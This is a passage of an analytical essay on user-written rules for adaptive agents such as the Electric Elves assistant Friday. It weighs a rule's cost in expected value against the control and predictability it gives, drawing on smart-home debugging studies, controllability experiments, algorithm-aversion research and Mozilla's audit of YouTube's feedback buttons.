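But a conflict check misses any mistake that is consistent with the user's other rules. It would miss both the lunch rule that covers only 12:00 and the statement that starts the vacuum cleaner when the curtain opens. Warnings about suspicious patterns catch somewhat more, but whether a rule is a mistake can depend entirely on what the user who wrote it wanted. McCall and colleagues found that participants did not always mind the patterns that researchers had labelled as problems.

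A counterexample shows the user a sequence of events that breaks a rule, but on its own it may not help much. Wickström (2025) complains in *Computer Says No* that tools for testing web applications often report only that a test failed, perhaps with a record of events that the developer must compare with the formula. He argues that the tool should explain the failure. McCall and colleagues tested three amounts of explanation with people repairing faulty smart-home rules. One group learned only which rule was involved, another also learned the state of the home at the time, and a third received the whole sequence of events. Participants did best when they had some information about the state of the home.

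AutoTap can also repair rules automatically. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately damaged trigger-action rules in 25 ways, AutoTap restored compliance with the user's statement in 23 cases. It also wrote working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct statements that participants had produced. Both tests started from correct statements. If the statement is wrong, automatic repair makes the home follow the wrong statement more reliably. An ordinary counterexample has the same limitation, because it shows where behaviour breaks the rule but not whether the rule matches what the user intended.

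A preview can address that second gap by showing her what the agent will do under the rule. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) combined warnings with a simulation that users could step through one event at a time. In a small exploratory study with 15 people, the tool helped them find and understand problems. Research on debugging such rules started late. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe their study, *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, as the first empirical one to follow users through the whole process.

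A personal assistant such as Friday could preview a rule better than a smart home could, because it has a planner and a record of past decisions. It could replay last month's meetings with and without the new rule and list the decisions that would have changed. If the user had written "never delay my meetings", the list would include delays she had welcomed, and she could narrow the rule.

This list would reveal rules that are too broad but not rules that are too narrow. A rule against 12:00 doesn't affect a delay to 12:15, so the list wouldn't include that delay. To expose the gap, Friday would have to show her cases just outside the rule and ask whether she wants to forbid those too. It could also show her the four sequences for her three o'clock meeting and let her mark the ones she accepts. The results of Greenman and colleagues suggest that people judge particular sequences more accurately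 than they write formulas, though none of these studies tested using near misses to correct a personal assistant's rules.

Users need this help more when a rule is too narrow. A user soon notices a rule that is too broad, because her agent keeps refusing or asking, but one that is too narrow causes no trouble until the agent does something she thought she had forbidden. Showing her a 12:15 meeting in advance might remind her of the nursery pickup, even though Friday has no feature for it.

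## What rules cost and what control they give

A rule can leave its user worse off even if it expresses exactly what she means, because it also blocks actions that would have turned out well. The agent can calculate part of that loss from its own model. The rest depends on how often the model is wrong and on how much she values knowing what her agent will do.

### The price of a rule

A rule can lower the best expected value that the agent can achieve. In the noon example, delaying the meeting was worth 8.8 points and asking the user was worth 6.5, so the rule against noon lowered that value by 2.3 points. By the agent's own model, a rule can never raise the value, since any policy that obeys the rule was also available without it. If the best policy obeys the rule anyway, the rule makes no difference to the value.

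How much value an agent loses by following a rule depends on what else the agent can do. When the agent could also start the 11:45 meeting without the user, the best policy under the rule was worth 7, so the loss fell to 1.8. Giving an agent more ways to act can therefore reduce the loss without weakening the rule, as a tape drive did for Weld and Etzioni's softbot.

The loss in value from two rules together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose the user also forbids her agent to interrupt her with questions. This rule alone causes no loss, because the agent would have delayed the meeting without asking. Combined with the noon rule, it prevents the agent from asking, which was the only good option left. If the agent can then only cancel the meeting, for a value of −20, the combined loss is 28.8 points, although the separate losses are 2.3 and 0. By contrast,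 a ban on delays and a ban on noon each cause a loss of 2.3 points, and the loss from both is still 2.3, since either one is enough to make the agent ask.

An agent with a planner can calculate how much a whole list of rules lowers its expected reward by solving its MDP once with the rules and once without. It could then show the user how a new rule would change that total before she saves it. But the display would omit anything the agent doesn't know about. It would show her the 2.3 points she gives up with the noon rule, but nothing for the nursery pickup.

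### When a rule pays for itself

A rule earns back its price when the agent's model is wrong. Let q be the probability that breaking the rule would be a mistake, and let L be how much worse off the mistake would leave the user than obeying would have. With probability 1 − q the model is right, and obeying the rule forgoes a gain of G. On average the rule pays when

qL > (1 − q)G, or equivalently q > G / (G + L)

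With G = 2.3 and L = 40, q has to exceed 2.3/42.3, or about 5.4%. The break-even probability falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

| Loss if the model is wrong (L) | Rule pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 50% |
| 10 | 18.7% |
| 40 | 5.4% |
| 400 | 0.6% |

L is an average over everything that might follow the agent's action. Delaying leads to a noon meeting only one time in ten, so L is 40 only if a noon meeting is about 423 points worse than the agent believes. Leaving a child waiting at nursery might be that bad, but losing a quiet lunch probably isn't, however strongly the user feels about it.

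The condition has the same form as Horvitz's threshold for acting, c/(c + b), but the agent would have trouble making the comparison itself for each meeting. It would need q, the probability that its model has left out something important, and it has only that model to estimate q with. An agent that has no feature for the nursery, for example, can't tell pickup days from other days. With a good estimate of q, deciding meeting by meeting should do better than a fixed rule, because q and L vary. The agent could allow for unknown errors by requiring a larger estimated gain before doing anything on its own, but it would then be just as cautious about three o'clock as about noon.

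The user knows which days are pickup days, so for her q is close to 1 on those days and close to 0 on the rest. This knowledge helps more if she can put it into the rule. If she collects the child on one working day in five, a rule that applies only on those days is worth 0.2 × 40, or 8 points per late meeting on average. A blanket rule, which applies every day, is worth 8 − 0.8 × 2.3, or about 6.2. If she collects the child on only one day in twenty, the narrow rule is still worth 2 points, while the blanket rule loses about 0.2. Friday's users had no feature for pickup days, so they could write only the blanket rule.

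She knows more than the agent only about facts outside its model. An agent that has recorded 300 delays can estimate better than she can how often a delayed meeting is delayed again. If she bans noon because she overestimates that risk, the rule may do more harm than good.

### What changes as the model improves

Suppose the agent learns to recognise pickup days from the user's calendar, and q falls from 10% to 1%. The blanket rule then goes from gaining about 1.9 points per late meeting to losing about the same amount. If she wrote the rule to supply knowledge the agent lacked, she now has good reason to relax it.

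She may find it hard to tell when to remove the rule. After about 55 independent decisions without an error, she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5.4%. But the rule stops the agent from making those decisions, so she never gets that evidence. The agent could record what it would have done and ask her afterwards whether that would have been right, which takes some of her time but doesn't put any meeting at noon. She would need more evidence if the loss from an error were larger. At L = 400, she would need more than 500 decisions without an error. Scerri and colleagues report that some Electric Elves users had fewer than 20 monitored meetings in seven months, while the busiest had a little over 250.

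The wish for predictability can survive all this. Let V be what it is worth to the user, per late meeting, to know in advance what the agent will do. The rule then pays when

qL + V > (1 − q)G

With a perfect model, q is zero, and the rule is worth keeping if V is above G, which is 2.3 points here. V would include being able to make lunch plans without checking her calendar and not having to arrive early in case Friday decides she is late.

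A supporter of learned models could answer that V should shrink as well. If the agent nearly always does what she would have wanted, she can predict its actions by asking herself what she wants. This is reasonable when a decision depends on preferences she is aware of, but less so when it depends on her colleagues' schedules or on how likely someone is to reply, since she doesn't have that information when she makes her plans.

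### Ten rules in Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues measured how users' rules affected Friday's planning, but not the rules' downsides. They collected every rule that Electric Elves users had written, ten distinct ones in all, and added them one at a time to an unconstrained version of the meeting MDP. They repeated this with the rules added in five different orders, and with three enlarged versions of the MDP in which Friday made decisions more often.

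Together, the ten rules eliminated 1,180 of the original 2,760 states, or about 43%. In the states that remained, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.289 to 2.476. The number of possible policies is so large that Scerri and colleagues give it as a logarithm, which the rules cut in half. Halving a logarithm means taking the square root of the original number, so if there had been 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, 10⁵⁰⁰ would be left. The rules were still far from determining Friday's behaviour, and the planner had many policies left to choose from.

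The rules also shortened planning time by 28% for the original MDP and by 53% for the largest version, which had 4,400 states. These figures include the time spent on constraint propagation.

None of these figures shows how much a rule lowers the expected value of the best policy. A rule that removes hundreds of states doesn't lower it at all if the best policy would never have visited them, whereas the noon rule in the example excluded only two times and lowered it by 2.3 points. Scerri and colleagues could have measured this loss with the same software by comparing the expected value before and after adding each rule. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the users were better off. And since no single user was able or willing to supply ten rules, the fully constrained Friday didn't represent any one user's rules. An agent with two or three rules would have lost fewer states and saved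 less time.

The rules also didn't address some of users' concerns. Some felt they had less privacy because Friday monitored their location and posted it on a web page, and there was concern about the security of the credit card numbers it used to order lunch. A rule written in terms of meeting times and responses could restrict Friday's decisions about a meeting, but not what it observed or published.

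### Costs that fall on colleagues

The burden of a user's rule can fall mostly on other people. Suppose a user is in her office, a small meeting is about to start, and she has forbidden her agent, Friday, to decide anything until she has answered. Scerri and colleagues compared four strategies for this situation. Only asking and waiting indefinitely obeys her rule, and it is worth −277. The best of the others, asking, delaying the meeting and then deciding, is worth 42.05. Under the model's exponential penalty for waiting, her rule therefore loses about 319 points, nearly all of it the time of people sitting in the meeting room.

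A slightly looser rule, requiring Friday only to ask before it decides, would sacrifice nothing, because the best strategy already does this. She may well prefer the stricter rule, since the looser one lets Friday act before she answers. But her colleagues also have a stake in her choice, and they had no way to weigh in through the tool for entering rules.

Friday's reward function combines the burdens on the user and the team, so a single figure calculated from it for a rule's effect doesn't show who bears the burden. Friday could split that figure into the function's separate terms and tell its user that the rule will save her one phone message and take twenty minutes of her colleagues' time. A research group could also agree that members may write whatever rules they like about their own lunch hours, but must put a time limit on any rule that makes others wait.

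### Control over when a system adapts

Experiments with simpler adaptive systems give some idea of how much people value control for its own sake. In *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002) tested a conference website where visitors could list talks and posters that interested them. Two versions of the site recommended events similar to those a visitor had already chosen. In one, the recommendations changed every time the visitor edited the list. In the other, they changed only when the visitor clicked an "Update" button, which amounts to a rule that the system may not adapt until told to. A third version made no recommendations.

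Eighteen people, all male and nearly all students, used each version for seven minutes, in varying order. They looked for events that matched the interests described in a made-up email from a colleague, and found about as many relevant events with each version. With the button, they saw only 30% as many updates and 59% as many recommendations as with automatic updates, but on average they accepted and rejected exactly as many recommendations. The additional recommendations from automatic updates mostly went unanswered, often because another update replaced them before anyone could respond.

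So the restriction had no measurable downside here, but most participants did not prefer it. Opinions were sharply divided. One man wrote, "I hate having the information appear automatically". Another found the repeated clicking too time-consuming, and a third forgot about the button and worked without any recommendations. The participant who found the most relevant events liked both versions and wanted to be able to switch between them.

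With so few people, Jameson and Schwarzkopf could have missed a slight overall preference. But the division among participants suggests that V varies a lot between users and may be negative for some of them, which is a reason to let each user decide whether to have a rule rather than build one in for everybody. Jameson and Schwarzkopf caution that a user can't be expected to consider everything that matters to this choice, such as how quickly the system's model improves or how slow her connection is. They suggest a compromise in which the system estimates the benefit of each update and the user sets the minimum benefit that justifies one.

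One advantage of the button, consistent with the earlier arithmetic, is that a visitor could keep the restriction while q was high and drop it later. He could ignore the recommendations until the site had seen enough of his choices to make good ones. But a restriction can also backfire, as in an example Jameson and Schwarzkopf take from research by Shari Trewin. A user with a physical impairment may be unable to operate a keyboard well enough to start the process that would adjust it to her. If the computer may never change a setting without her command, she has less control than if it adapts on its own.

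### Predictability against accuracy

The hotlist experiment varied who controlled the changes. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) varied how easy the changes were to understand. The researchers added a toolbar to a version of Microsoft Word and copied into it eight buttons that the user might need next. In the predictable versions, these were always the eight most recently used buttons. In the others, the toolbar changed at random, to imitate the worst case of an algorithm that nobody can follow. The researchers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

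Twenty-three people used all four combinations, clicking 60 buttons in each, and rated them on a seven-point scale:

| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Useful | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| Frustrating | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| Felt in control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |

Accuracy mattered more than predictability on most measures, although Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and for how much people used the toolbar. People worked faster with the more accurate toolbars and found them more useful and less frustrating, while predictability made no significant difference to any of these. When the button they needed was in the toolbar, people used it there 86% of the time at the higher accuracy and 71% at the lower.

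The exception was the rating for feeling in control, which predictability raised by an average of one point and higher accuracy by a little under a point. Both effects were significant. People felt about as much in control with an easy-to-understand toolbar that was right half the time as with a hard-to-understand one that was right 70% of the time. Gajos and colleagues conclude that neither quality can fully make up for a loss of the other.

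This supports the view that V is real and partly separate from accuracy, but also the view that most users would give up some predictability for a large improvement in performance. The tradeoff might be different for a personal assistant. When the toolbar was wrong, the participant glanced at it, saw that the button wasn't there and went to the menu, whereas an assistant's error could mean a missed nursery pickup. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in the break-even condition the size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. The experiment also compared only two levels of accuracy, and a gain of 5 percentage points instead of 20 might not have outweighed the loss of predictability.

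Another reason not to read the result as evidence against fixed rules is that participants were judging an unpredictable algorithm that already worked within a hard limit. In every version, the ordinary menus and toolbars stayed where they were, and only one clearly marked area of the screen could change. Even participants with the random toolbar could count on finding any button in its usual place. Gajos and colleagues chose this kind of layout because previous research had found it better than an interface with no adaptation.

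### How a little control affects use

If people won't use an agent without rules, the drawbacks of the rules matter less, because the alternative is no agent at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report evidence of such reluctance in forecasting. People often refuse to rely on a statistical model once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own forecasts are worse. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to use the model if they could change its forecasts.

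In the first study, 288 people estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a model's estimates, which they were told were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't change the model's estimates, 32% chose to use the model. When they could change each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the estimates completely, 73% did. Both of these groups were also more accurate on average than the group that couldn't change anything, mainly because more of them used the model.

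The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied how large a change the participants could make:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The differences between the last three groups were not statistically significant. People didn't use all the control they had. On average, those who could change an estimate by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 5, and those who could change it by up to 2 changed it by 1.33. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the estimates were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

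The noon rule reduces the agent's value from 8.8 to 6.5, or by 26%. If an unused agent is worth nothing, the rule makes up for this loss as long as it makes people at least 35% more likely to use the agent. In the second study, the option to adjust raised use from 47% to about 70%, an increase of nearly half. By this rough calculation, if the noon rule raised use by as much, it would be worth having even if it never prevented a mistake.

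The comparison between changing a forecast and writing a rule is loose. The participants looked at each estimate and corrected it on the spot, whereas a rule applies to decisions the user never sees, and none of them had to use a model for months. A change of 2 percentiles also did almost as much for acceptance as a change of 10, even though 2 percentiles hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. A company could therefore win its users' trust by offering control that makes very little difference, so users' satisfaction with an agent's settings is poor evidence that the settings protect them.

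### Feedback that YouTube only partly follows

In those experiments, the controls worked as the researchers said they would. A commercial system may instead treat a user's instruction as more evidence of her taste. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) audits the controls that YouTube gives people who want fewer videos of a certain kind. Mozilla followed 22,722 volunteers from December 2021 to June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022).

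The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own kinds of feedback in each of four groups and did nothing in a control group. Mozilla collected almost 568 million recommendations, and its researchers examined about 40,000 pairs of videos by hand to judge whether YouTube was still recommending what people had rejected.

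Tubefilter (2022) gives the share of bad recommendations in each group, and Engadget gives the reduction compared with the control group:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

(Tubefilter describes the first column of figures as percentages of participants, but Mozilla's *Quantitative study* defines the rate as a percentage of video pairs.)

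Because Mozilla assigned the groups at random, differences between the people who usually click each button can't explain the pattern. MIT Technology Review (2022) distinguishes controls that express a feeling from controls that give an order, and reports that the orders worked better. That would make sense if YouTube weighs a dislike against everything else it has recorded about a viewer, but outsiders can't confirm this because YouTube reveals little about its algorithm.

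YouTube objected to the audit, saying that Mozilla had misunderstood its systems. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Mozilla concedes that it isn't clear whether one click on one video should suppress everything on the same subject, and that someone who keeps watching similar videos may give YouTube good reason to recommend more of them.

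The objection matters because "Don't recommend channel" covers only one channel, while the audit can count a similar video from a different channel as a bad recommendation. The 43% therefore doesn't measure how often YouTube disobeyed its users. But MIT Technology Review also reports that videos from a channel can still appear after a viewer has asked YouTube to stop recommending it, which a dispute about topics doesn't excuse. A filter that checked each video's channel against the viewer's list would prevent this, just as the "never" rules in Yan's experiment stopped everything they covered.

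Viewers can't easily find out which of their instructions are binding. Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers and a control group to learn that a dislike removes about one unwanted recommendation in eight. Many of the 2,757 people it surveyed relied on trial and error, and 39.3% felt that the controls had no effect, according to DataEthics. Every control did have some effect, but one viewer would struggle to notice a fall in unwanted recommendations from 39% to 35%.

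Some of the participants had given up on the buttons. Engadget reports that they limited what YouTube learned by watching videos while logged out or connected to a VPN, which hides a viewer's location and internet address. A viewer who logs out to watch one video keeps it out of her account's history, but while she watches she loses her personal recommendations, which a dependable rule would have let her keep.
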